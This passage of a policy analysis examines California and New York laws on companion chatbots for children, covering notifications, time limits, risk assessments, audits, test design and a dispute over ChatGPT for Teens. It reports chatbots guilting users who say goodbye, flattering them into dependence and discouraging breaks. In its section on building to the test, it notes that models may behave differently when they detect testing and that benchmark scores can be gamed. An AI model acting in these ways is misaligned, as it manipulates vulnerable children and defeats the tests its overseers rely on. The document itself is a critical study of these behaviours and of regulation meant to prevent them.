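New York's rule also restricts the use of information rather than its storage, and its effect is much broader. Brinsa repeats another example from the Future of Privacy Forum: a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar containing peanuts. The rule may bar the chatbot from using the earlier disclosure to warn her. The law doesn't define a session either. If closing the app ends one, the chatbot might have to ignore an allergy the child mentioned five minutes earlier.

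### Notifications and rewards

Notifications bring users back after they have stopped using an app. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular companion apps in November 2025, from sign-up to cancelled subscription. Across Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, it recorded 276 dark patterns, designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive, and turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens. Linky and Paradot also gave users virtual currency for turning notifications on.

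Research on phones supports reducing notifications, but not necessarily eliminating them. In *Batching Smartphone Notifications Can Improve Well-Being* (2019), Fitz and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive notifications as usual, in batches or not at all. People who got three batches a day reported better moods and more control over their phones. Those who got none reported more anxiety and fear of missing out. With an AI companion, no human friend is waiting for a reply, so a child has less to miss and should find it easier to go without notifications.

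Adam's Law mentions only push notifications, so an operator could still send an email. However, a message suggesting that the child needs to come back often would conflict with a separate rule on what the chatbot says. New York has no rule specifically on notifications. Its ban on unprompted emotional content would probably block "I'm worried about you, where are you?" but not "Your new story is ready".

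Some companion chatbots use rewards to bring people back. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users virtual currency for opening the app each day, and all three have levels that measure the user's "relationship" with a character. Higher levels unlock features such as greater intimacy. Linky also has games in which users spend currency to draw random cards, as on a slot machine. Users lose a reward if they miss a day, and lose everything they have built up if they leave for good. Rauh and colleagues recorded these designs as of late 2025 but did not test their effect on use, and the designs may have changed since.

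California's law stops a chatbot from asking a child for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going, but it doesn't prohibit daily coin rewards or relationship levels. Its ban on dark patterns covers only the safety features and controls that the law requires. A 2025 California Assembly analysis of SB 243 describes a draft that would have required reasonable steps against emotionally manipulative strategies for maximising engagement, a duty that neither California law contains. New York's engagement rule applies only where engagement overrides a safety guardrail, so a harmless-looking daily bonus may be lawful there too, unless the attorney general adds it to the list. A ban on rewards for returning or for longer use would be easier to check than almost anything in either law.

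### Closing questions, guilt and flattery

Many chatbots end a reply with a question or an offer to do more. People are used to answering questions, so this prolongs conversations that would otherwise have ended. No published experiment seems to have isolated how much time this adds. An operator could easily run one by removing closing questions for a random group of users.

Neither state bans closing questions in general, and a ban would be a mistake. A good tutor asks a pupil to explain her answer, and a good reply to someone with suicidal thoughts invites them to keep talking. New York's ban on unprompted emotional questions could interfere with helping suicidal users. If a boy says he wants to die and then changes the subject to football, a chatbot's question about how he is feeling ten minutes later may count as unprompted. In ordinary chats, operators could drop closing questions late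 at night and after the user says goodbye.

A chatbot's influence over use is easiest to observe when the user says goodbye. When Rauh and colleagues told each app that they were leaving and would delete it, Nomi's character wrote, "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss them deeply. Linky and Replika asked the user to explain the decision. HiWaifu's character was slightly reproachful but walked away. These were single messages, so they don't show how often the apps respond this way.

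De Freitas and colleagues studied such farewells more systematically in a Harvard Business School working paper, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They found guilt, neediness and hints of something left unsaid in real companion apps, then tested these tactics in experiments with adults. People kept chatting after they had said goodbye, mainly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. This is some of the best evidence for any rule on engagement, since the researchers changed the farewell and measured what people did next. But they measured only the minutes after a goodbye, and an annoyed user may be less likely to return the next day.

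Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks or claiming to have emotions, while New York bans emotional appeals altogether. An operator can test for these behaviors cheaply by sending the chatbot ten thousand goodbye messages and reading the replies.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with models that either sided with them or didn't. Participants trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again, even though it made them less inclined to repair the conflict. To show how hard it is to write a rule against flattery, the Future of Privacy Forum, as Brinsa reports, gives the example of a chatbot that tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." California would probably allow this as proportionate praise if the child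 had just disclosed something painful, but New York might not.

### Romance and other roles

A romantic persona combines several of these features, since a partner is expected to remember the user, miss them and want them to return. Agarwal and colleagues found that romantic partners and "soulmates" were the roles most likely to dominate users' thoughts and routines, in 29% and 32% of exchanges respectively. In the chat logs of people with delusions, romantic messages were also associated with longer conversations. Both findings are correlations, but removing romance from a child's chatbot has so little downside that stronger evidence is hardly necessary.

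Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from showing romantic interest in a child, claiming a special understanding based on a unique relationship, or encouraging reliance on them for emotional support. These rules cover chatbots that play boyfriends and best friends well, but they cover one that plays a strict fitness coach badly, even though coaches were the role most associated with disrupted lives.

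New York's ban on professional relationships and authority roles covers the coach, but it also seems to cover a chatbot that introduces itself as a child's Spanish tutor. A company could probably drop the persona and keep the lessons, but it would be better to restrict the behavior that makes a role harmful, such as commands to skip school or ignore friends, than to ban the role.

### How a two-hour limit can allow six hours

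Because California's daily limit applies to each operator separately, a child can get more time by switching companies, though not by switching from a pirate to a princess in the same app. Suppose a 15-year-old has accounts with three operators, all of which follow the law:

| Time | Chatbot | Total with that operator |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 p.m. | Operator A | 1 hour |
| 5 to 6 p.m. | Operator B | 1 hour |
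| 6 to 7 p.m. | Operator C | 1 hour |
| 7 to 8 p.m. | Operator A | 2 hours |
| 8 to 9 p.m. | Operator B | 2 hours |
| 9 to 10 p.m. | Operator C | 2 hours |

A user can chat for six hours without a break, spending two hours on each of three companies' apps, without any operator breaking either limit. With *n* operators, the lawful maximum is 2*n* hours a day. This holds even if all the apps run on the same underlying model, because the law applies the limits separately to each company that offers a chatbot.

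The law limits a child's session to one hour but doesn't say how long the child must stay away before starting another. If closing and reopening the app is enough, the limit only briefly interrupts use. Operators should set a minimum break, perhaps 15 or 30 minutes, and explain it to the child.

Counting time on the device is the obvious way to close the loophole between companies. Apple and Google already let parents set limits for a whole category of apps, and California already requires operating systems to send chatbot apps an age signal. The operating system could also keep a shared total and report to each app only whether any time remains. This would miss time on a school laptop or a friend's phone, and it would give Apple and Google still more control over other companies' products. But the alternative, having rival operators exchange records of when a child uses their chatbots, would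 be much worse for the child's privacy.

Teenagers' average use of ChatGPT is low, which suggests that few will reach even one operator's limit. The limit matters for a small group of very heavy users, who are also the most motivated to open a second app when they reach it.

### Whether reminders and time limits work

SB 243 requires an operator that knows a user is a minor to remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Adam's Law repeals this rule and instead requires usage reminders and periodic notices that the chatbot is an AI, but sets no interval for them. Three hours was already a long interval, since a child who started at eight in the evening might not see the first reminder until eleven.

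No published trial appears to have tested break reminders or time limits on chatbots, so the evidence comes from other products. Reminders have been tested most in gambling. Bjørseth and colleagues (2021) pooled studies of pop-up messages that interrupt play and found moderate effects on gamblers' behaviour, but many of the studies used simulated gambling, in which participants had no real losses to win back.

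A time limit that teenagers can dismiss does little to reduce their use of social media. In 2023 TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, who could enter a passcode to continue. According to internal documents that became public in a Kentucky lawsuit in 2024, average daily use fell only from 108.5 minutes to 107.

Firmer limits can work when people want them. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) found that American adults cut their use of social media and similar apps by about 16% when given an app that let them limit their own future phone use. In *No More FOMO* (Hunt and colleagues, 2018), students who were asked to spend no more than ten minutes a day on each of three social networks were less lonely and less depressed after three weeks than students who carried on as usual. Participants in both studies had volunteered, so the results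 may not apply to a 13-year-old whose limits are set by law.

Compulsory limits have been tried mostly on games, with poor results. In 2011 South Korea began barring children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. Researchers found at most tiny gains in sleep, and the legislature voted to repeal the rule in 2021. In 2019 China limited minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming declined. Their data didn't separate children from adults, so a fall among children could have gone undetected. Children could also have used their parents' accounts to evade the limit.

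California's limit is firmer than TikTok's, because the child can't lift it herself, but it is easier to get around than a limit on the whole device. It will probably reduce use of any single app a good deal and total chatbot use by less. The most important question is whether children sleep better as a result. Because the limits begin in July 2027 and only in California, researchers could compare heavy users there with similar teenagers elsewhere before and after that date, if operators gave them the data.

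### When the limit causes distress

A limit affects the most attached children most, and some of them will be distressed by it. Users mourned when Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, and participants in Kirk and colleagues' study, who had access for only a month, grew sadder as the end approached. Some teenagers in Namvarpour and colleagues' study said that age restrictions had taken away something that helped them cope, and some asked for time to adjust and for alternatives.

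Withdrawal is one of the signs of compulsive use, so a child who panics at losing a chatbot may be the child who most needs to use it less. Such distress is a reason to introduce limits gradually, but it doesn't prove that the limits are wrong. Before Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors in November 2025, it capped them at two hours a day and lowered the cap over several weeks. An operator preparing for July 2027 could do the same with its heaviest users, and could warn a child ten minutes before each session ends so that a story can reach a stopping point. The closing message should be plain, because a tearful goodbye from a character would make the limit another source of guilt.

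The more serious danger is that a limit cuts off help. Suppose that, 58 minutes into a one-hour limit, a girl says she has been thinking about killing herself. The time limit in Adam's Law has no exception for a crisis, although the same law requires the operator to give her timely support and a clear referral. An operator can meet both duties by closing the ordinary chat and leaving a screen that connects her directly to a helpline. But she would still lose the conversation two minutes after confiding, and suicide-prevention specialists advise against that kind of hard stop. The legislature should let an operator suspend the limit while its crisis response protocol is active. Some children would learn to mention suicide to get more time, but that is a much smaller problem than shutting out children who are suicidal.

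## Testing before release and auditing afterwards

Testing whether a chatbot replies safely to a suicidal 14-year-old takes hundreds of conversations, and California leaves most of this work to operators. From July 2027, operators must assess the risks to children before releasing a chatbot, and the largest must also hire an outside auditor by 2029.

### The risk assessment

Adam's Law, as published on GovBuddy, requires an operator to complete a risk assessment before making a new or substantially modified companion chatbot available in California. A modification is substantial if it "materially changes" how the chatbot functions or performs. A new underlying model would usually count, and a new set of instructions and filters for teenagers probably would too. A chatbot already on the market in July 2027 needs no assessment until its operator next makes such a change, but most operators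 update their products so often that this gap should soon close.

The assessment must contain:

- a summary of the results of any evaluation of each covered harm;
- a high-level description of the operator's methods;
- citations to the public benchmarks (shared sets of test cases with a scoring method) and research it consulted;
- a description of any tests that don't rely on public benchmarks;
- a description of any child-safety organisation, expert or researcher who helped develop new methods.

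An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify running no other evaluations. This requirement is valuable because a benchmark designed to work on every product can't test one company's parental alerts or memory settings. But the law doesn't specify what counts as a good justification, and it sets no pass mark or minimum number of test conversations.

The operator must then take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" each risk to children it found. Suppose a chatbot praised skipping meals in 12 of 200 test conversations. A useful record would include that result, what the engineers changed, the result of the same test afterwards, and who decided the remaining risk was acceptable. Auditors will later have to describe how the operator tested its mitigations, so a company that records only the change will have problems at the audit.

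One assessment can cover a set of comparable chatbots. The operator of an app with thousands of characters will rely heavily on this provision and should test the riskiest characters rather than typical ones. The law doesn't require the operator to publish the assessment or send it to the state. Parents see only a child safety policy, which describes the protections in general terms.

### The audits

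The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before the chatbot's public release if that is later, and further audits follow every two years. An operator also needs an audit before releasing a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. An operator that finds no increase avoids paying for the extra audit.

The auditor reports whether the operator has set up and followed the policies it needs to comply with the law, and describes any material deviations. The operator must provide all reasonably necessary documents, although it can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The law doesn't require the auditor to test the chatbot, but a careful auditor would still rerun a random sample of the operator's tests and add some new ones, because the paperwork can be complete even if the tests were badly designed.

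California's legislature wrote two versions of the audit section. The first contains detailed rules on auditor independence and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The second omits both and applies if a companion law on AI auditors takes effect by 1 January 2027. Governor Newsom has signed that law, so the second version will probably apply.

*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), the companion law, supplies the missing independence rules. Auditors must register with the state and may not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They can't audit their own work or seek a job with the company during the audit. They can't assign anyone to the audit who held a responsible role in the audited work at that company within the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants may follow their profession's rules instead.

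Existing operators may use auditors whom the new independence rules don't yet bind for their first audits. Those audits are due by 1 January 2029, the day registration becomes compulsory and the state's deadline for opening the register. Adam's Law still requires an "independent third-party auditor", but the version likely to apply doesn't define independence. An earlier draft, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have required the attorney general to set standards for auditors by 2028.

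After an audit, the operator has 30 business days to send the attorney general a summary and 90 days to post a high-level summary on its website. The attorney general can obtain the full report "for cause" but must keep it confidential. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed list of weaknesses would help people get past the safeguards. But the law could have required operators to publish failure rates for each harm, which would reveal much less.

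Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which spares startups a large expense, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. Replika and Character.AI, which did far worse than ChatGPT in the test of two stages of crisis described earlier, almost certainly fall below the threshold. A threshold based on the number of child users would match the risk better.

### Building a test

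A tester first has to decide what a good reply would contain. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental-health prompts in advance and marked 201 as needing a crisis resource, such as a hotline. Setting the standard beforehand keeps graders from adjusting it to suit the replies.

Clinicians can then help write the simulated users. Each needs a history, an opening message and instructions on how much to reveal as the conversation continues. One of the organisation's profiles was Amara, a suicidal 14-year-old with an abusive father, who insists that the chatbot is her only support. Because of her history, the usual advice to tell a parent could put her in danger. The set should also include users who need no help, such as a student writing about *Romeo and Juliet*, or a chatbot that treats everyone as a patient will score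 well.

Testers can play the user's side of the conversation with a fixed script, a language model or a person. A script is easy to repeat but can't respond to what the chatbot writes. A language model can respond, though it may be more cooperative than a real teenager. People are the most realistic and the most expensive. Whichever method they choose, testers should use the finished app, because a test of the bare model would miss the filters, memory and alerts that a child gets. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes using accounts set up for children or teens, where possible, with the normal protections switched on.

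Each test conversation needs to be run several times because the model's replies vary. If a chatbot mishandles a situation one time in ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and ten runs still have a 35% chance of missing it.

Clinicians can't read tens of thousands of replies, so most large tests use a language model as a grader and have people check a sample. The testers then have to measure how well the graders agree. Simple percentages can mislead when most replies are safe, and statisticians often use Cohen's kappa instead:

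κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of replies on which two graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each grader marks 90 of 100 replies safe and 10 unsafe, and they agree on 88. They would agree on 82 by chance, so κ is only 0.33. Of the ten replies each grader marked unsafe, they agree on just four. The testers should rewrite the grading instructions before they trust any failure rate based on them.

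### Public benchmarks and what they leave out

Operators can already use several public tests. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) scores chatbots on 5,000 health conversations using guides written by physicians. In VERA-MH (2025), from the mental-health company Spring Health, one model plays a person at risk of suicide and another grades the chatbot. Spiral-Bench (2025), by the independent developer Sam Paech, tests for sycophancy and encouragement of delusions in simulated 20-turn conversations. Moore and colleagues' DelusionEval replays real conversations.

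Some companies also publish results from their own tests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company has added under-18 evaluations to its system cards, the safety reports it issues with new models.

| Test | Main subject | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Quality of health advice | How a conversation develops, since the model writes only the last reply |
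| VERA-MH | Suicide risk | Eating disorders, delusions, sexual content |
| Spiral-Bench | Sycophancy and delusion | Memory over days, the finished app |
| DelusionEval | Delusional conversations | Teenagers; conversations that a better first reply would have changed |
| OpenAI's under-18 evaluations | Self-harm, eating disorders, violence, sexual content, age-restricted goods | Parental alerts, age prediction, time limits |

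None of these five tests measures whether a child sleeps less or withdraws from friends after months of use, so an operator could cite them all in its risk assessment and still know very little about compulsive use.

### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose a chatbot gets through 300 crisis conversations without a failure. If each conversation fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* conversations without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result can't rule out at 95% confidence:

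*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Conversations, all without failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures at that rate in 100,000 crisis conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true failure rate could be far lower than these limits, even zero, but 300 conversations without a failure are still compatible with a rate of 1,000 failures per 100,000 conversations.

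The runs also have to be independent. Repeated runs of one script aren't, because a chatbot that handles a script well once will probably do so again. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per script and ρ measures how alike those runs are, from 0 to 1. With 15 scripts, 20 runs of each and a ρ of 0.3, the 300 runs are equivalent to only about 45 independent ones, and the highest failure rate not ruled out rises to between 6% and 7%. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore write more scripts and repeat each one less often.

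### OpenAI's promises and the test of ChatGPT for Teens

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, it promised stronger protections by default. Parents with linked accounts would receive alerts about eating disorders in addition to the existing alerts, and teenagers would get reminders to take breaks. ChatGPT would not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it had feelings. The product runs on ordinary ChatGPT, with added settings, instructions, classifiers and interface features.

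Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had already tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts that summer. It repeated the tests between 25 August and 28 September, for a total of more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. This is a rare public before-and-after test of a safety update. *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the methods and the findings.

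#### Parental alerts

The testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts and linked each to a parent's. Playing Amara and three other teenagers in crisis, they held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, each lasting five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert. Two older accounts, on which testers had discussed such subjects for weeks, produced four alerts. The two before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first crisis message. The two after the launch arrived within an hour. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

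OpenAI replied that the accounts had not finished linking and that "the bulk of their testing may have begun and concluded" before the parental controls were active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Linking takes about three hours, a detail OpenAI added to its help pages after reviewing the institute's draft. The institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours and others for less. It stood by its interpretation.

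The institute should have published how many accounts had been linked for long enough, because the strength of the test depends on it. Six such accounts with no alerts would suggest that ChatGPT sends alerts in fewer than 40% of such conversations, while only one would show almost nothing. OpenAI's objection also weakens the theory about account history, because the accounts that produced alerts had been in use for weeks, which gave them plenty of time to finish linking.

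But the objection doesn't fully excuse the product. A mother who linked her account because she was worried about her son that night would have had no reason to expect a three-hour wait. The alerts for eating disorders also began only on 10 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI announced them. The institute measured only missing alerts, though, and a system that sent one after every alarming message would frighten many families unnecessarily.

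#### Crisis replies

On the 201 prompts that the psychiatrists had marked, the share of replies offering a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical resource fell from 77% to 74%. This is the basis for the institute's headline finding that ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the referrals it should have made. The figure for hotlines alone fell from 33% to 23%, with large differences between subjects:

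| Subject | Replies naming a hotline before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

Other changes were mixed. Clinicians judged much of the advice sound, and the share of replies involving a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. But ChatGPT asked a question, such as whether the user felt faint, in nearly every reply to these prompts before the launch and in only 13% afterwards. Replies became about half as long but harder to read, with the reading level on matched prompts rising from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade. During one conversation about hearing voices, the app asked the tester to compare two versions of a reply.

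The headline result doesn't count advice to tell a trusted adult, so many of the responses with "missed" referrals probably still directed the teenager to a person. The three-point fall could also be chance, even if the 201 prompts are treated as independent. The ten-point fall in hotline referrals is harder to dismiss, but the institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the test can't show that the teen settings caused the decline.

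OpenAI counters that its own, larger data show more hotline resources displayed to users under 18 over the period. Both findings could be true, because displays will rise if more teenagers use the app or if ChatGPT offers hotlines to people who don't need them. The institute found that ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 ADHD prompts that didn't warrant one. OpenAI's answer doesn't give the share of real crises that got a suitable reply, which is the measure that matters. The institute's evidence is better on this point because anyone can see what it counted.

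#### Role-play and friendship

ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, both before and after the launch. But when a tester wrote as though the two were already a couple, it sometimes answered as the partner. It also continued some violent scenes after announcing a limit, although OpenAI's rules for under-18s forbid first-person violent role-play even when it isn't graphic.

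OpenAI fell furthest short on its promise about feelings. The institute tested 168 prompts about friendship and growing up on a 13-year-old's account and a 17-year-old's, and most replies were much the same as before the launch. ChatGPT still named a favourite colour and things it was "especially into". When a tester mentioned that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to it, ChatGPT replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." OpenAI's published objections don't address these transcripts, which are the clearest evidence that the product doesn't match its promises.

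Break reminders appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, both times in single chats of more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions that the testers split across several chats.

#### Age prediction and the rating

The institute tested for seven days and found that adult accounts never switched to the teen version. OpenAI told Axios that predicting a user's age can take up to two weeks, and that users get some extra protection in the meantime. The test was therefore too short to show that the system fails. But by OpenAI's account, a 13-year-old who registers as an adult may go two weeks without the full teen protections, even after stating her age.

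The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until independent tests show that the safeguards work. The rating combines the severity and likelihood of harm. On Common Sense Media's scale, a severe harm makes a product unacceptable unless that harm is unlikely. ChatGPT's replies also fell short of the institute's 95% standard for crisis referrals in three of the five most serious categories: suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and disordered eating.

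The standard is demanding, which is reasonable when a miss could be fatal. But the rating doesn't estimate how many teenagers ChatGPT harms, and the institute found that ChatGPT generally didn't give instructions for self-harm or restrictive diets. The test supports fixing the alerts and crisis replies quickly, but not removing teenagers' access, because nobody measured what help they would lose or which chatbot they would use instead.

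Both sides have a stake in the dispute. OpenAI is defending a product, while Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter rules and receives money from OpenAI, as ABC News notes. A bigger problem for the results is that the institute didn't calculate how well its graders agreed, so nobody can tell how much the scores depend on who read the replies.

### Monitoring after release

Even a thorough test covers only the situations its designers imagined, but incident reports can reveal others. Adam's Law lets outsiders report incidents to the operator and complain to the attorney general, but it doesn't require the operator to investigate a report, answer it or pass it on. An operator needn't tell the state even when it knows that a child has died as a result of conversations with its chatbot. By contrast, American drug companies must generally report a serious and unexpected side effect to the Food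 and Drug Administration within 15 days.

A useful incident report would record the date, the chatbot version, whether the account had teen protections, and what the operator did next. It would also include the conversation if the family consented. Such reports can show that a type of failure exists but not how common it is, because most families never file one and nobody counts the conversations that went well.

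Operators need other measures for that. Torney and Radesky asked OpenAI how long alerts take, how often they fail, and how well the company detects teenagers who are logged out or give a false age. An early draft of SB 243, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have required operators to report each year how often a chatbot itself raised suicide with a user. That figure could reveal a fault that doesn't appear in referral counts.

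An operator could also have clinicians review a random sample of real conversations. Sampling only flagged users would miss everyone the detector overlooked. In the earlier example of a million users, the detector missed 150 people in crisis, or about one in every 6,600 unflagged users. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would probably contain one or two of them. Reviewers would find more by sampling more heavily from users who scored just below the threshold, and could then adjust their estimates to account for the uneven sampling.

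The ChatGPT for Teens test couldn't show what the teen settings changed, but a random rollout could have. OpenAI introduced the new features gradually. If it had chosen the first accounts at random and kept the underlying model the same for everyone, it could have compared the two groups' crisis replies. Accounts still waiting for the features would have kept their existing protections.

Outside researchers can do little of this without data from the companies. The draft of Adam's Law that would have set auditor standards also included a process for "qualified" researchers, but the signed law dropped it. The institute wants access to products before and after release, and data for building better tests. Teenagers' conversations are too sensitive to share freely, even without names. A company could let approved researchers run analyses on its secure computers and take away only totals, which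 would protect users better than sending out transcripts.

### Building to the test

Once a test score affects a company's reputation or legal position, its engineers have a reason to raise the score in the easiest way. Common Sense Media warns that a company can do better on a benchmark "without actually eliminating the underlying harms". If a test counts hotline numbers, a chatbot could get a perfect score by adding one to every reply, even though teenagers would soon learn to skip it.

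Testers can make this harder by scoring unnecessary referrals as well as missed ones, and by keeping some test conversations secret and replacing them regularly. A company can't easily check a failure in a conversation it isn't allowed to see, so testers could release each set of conversations when they replace it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that some models can distinguish a test from ordinary use and may behave differently. Testing with realistic profiles and normal consumer accounts reduces that risk. If a chatbot does much better in its published tests than in a random sample of real conversations, the auditor should trust the sample.

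## Enforcing the duties and defending them in court

An operator that breaks a design obligation may face legal action from a public prosecutor, an injured child, or both. It may argue in response that the obligation violates free speech rights or conflicts with federal law. Courts have ruled on few of these questions for chatbots, so the closest guide is often a decision about social media.

### Who can sue and what they must prove

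| Route | Who brings the case | What they must prove | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law, public | Attorney general, district attorneys, some city and county lawyers | A negligent or intentional breach | Penalties per affected child; the attorney general can also seek a court order |
| Adam's Law, private | A child, or a parent on the child's behalf | Breach of certain duties, and actual harm as a result | Compensation, legal fees, a court order |
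| SB 243 | Any injured person, including an adult | A breach and a resulting injury | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees and a court order |
| Product liability or negligence | An injured person or bereaved family | A defective product or careless conduct, which caused the injury | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages |
| Consumer-protection law | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state attorney general | An unfair or deceptive practice | Orders and, in many cases, penalties |

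According to the text of Adam's Law on GovBuddy, a child can sue over only five of its duties: the crisis response protocol, the reminders and similar safeguards, the default settings, the notices that the chatbot is an AI, and the measures against harmful replies. Only a prosecutor can act if the operator skips its risk assessment, fails to check ages or sells a child's data. A child claiming a financial loss must have lost more than $1,000.

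The child must also show that the breach caused the harm. If an operator wrongly left notifications on, and a girl hurt herself after a conversation she had started unprompted, the breach probably didn't cause her injury. The section doesn't mention children who have died, so their parents would have to rely on California's general rules for a dead person's claims, or sue for wrongful death.

SB 243 is easier to use for small injuries because it sets minimum damages of $1,000 per violation. Adam's Law removes SB 243's special rules for minors but keeps its crisis duty. A 16-year-old who told a chatbot she was suicidal and got no referral might therefore be able to sue under both laws.

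Product-liability suits can target people and companies that the statutes don't cover. Adam's Law applies to operators, but Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's founders and Google as well as the company itself. In California, a claimant can prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Alternatively, she can show that the design caused her injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This second test suits chatbot cases because the company holds most of the evidence about those benefits and risks.

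Adam's Law leaves these older claims intact and may strengthen them. California courts can presume negligence when a defendant breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent.

### The penalty for 10,000 children

Suppose an update wrongly switches on push notifications for 10,000 Californian children. Adam's Law allows up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one:

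- Negligent: 10,000 × $5,000 = $50 million
- Intentional: 10,000 × $15,000 = $150 million

If the update also switched on memory, a prosecutor could argue for two violations per child, which would double both figures. These are maximums, and California's Supreme Court expects judges to consider how blameworthy the defendant was, how the penalty compares with the harm, and whether the defendant can pay.

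The law doesn't define "affected child", and the definition could greatly change the penalty. Suppose an operator with 10,000 child users neglects to take reasonable measures against replies that discourage breaks, and one child in 200 receives such a reply. The maximum penalty for negligence would be $250,000 if only those 50 children count as affected, but $50 million if all 10,000 count because they used an inadequately protected product.

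A $50 million penalty would nearly equal what bidders have offered for Character.AI, but OpenAI could afford it. New York's 2025 companion law allows up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million for a year's violation, however many people it affects. California's formula is the better deterrent for a popular product because the maximum grows with the number of children affected.

Penalties go to the office that brought the case, or to a state enforcement fund if the attorney general brought it. This gives district attorneys a reason to take on difficult cases, but it may also encourage them to choose defendants based on how much they can pay rather than how dangerous they are.

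### Attorneys general and the FTC

State attorneys general have acted without waiting for the new laws. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) describes a letter in which the coalition demanded better safeguards from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others. The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law* reports that Kentucky sued the company and its founders the following month, seeking civil penalties and an order to stop the company from deploying what the state called dangerous technology.

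On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share lawyers and that long passages of the complaints are identical. Many of the accusations resemble those that Meta settled in August over teenagers' use of social media.

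The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices nationwide. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots that children use. The FTC sought the information for a study and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. Unless a company has broken a specific rule, such as the one on young children's data, the FTC generally can't fine it for a first deceptive claim. The FTC must first obtain an order prohibiting the practice and can then seek penalties if the company violates that order.

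Deception is often easier to prove than a dangerous design, because a prosecutor can compare what a company promised with what its product does. A company that advertises parental alerts risks liability if they don't arrive. It can avoid that risk by making no promise, so consumer law is a poor substitute for a duty to provide the safeguard.

### The *Garcia* ruling and the settlements

The leading decision came in May 2025, when Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's suit over her son's death go ahead. Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, such as poor age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in it. She let claims against Google continue but dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

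Conway also declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words assembled by a language model should qualify. But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. She left open whether chatbots have free-speech protection, although news reports sometimes present her decision as a ruling that they have none.

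No higher court will answer that question in Garcia's case, because Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle five suits, including hers, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent. The parties did not disclose the terms. Other courts may choose whether to follow Conway's preliminary ruling.

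### *Raine v. OpenAI*

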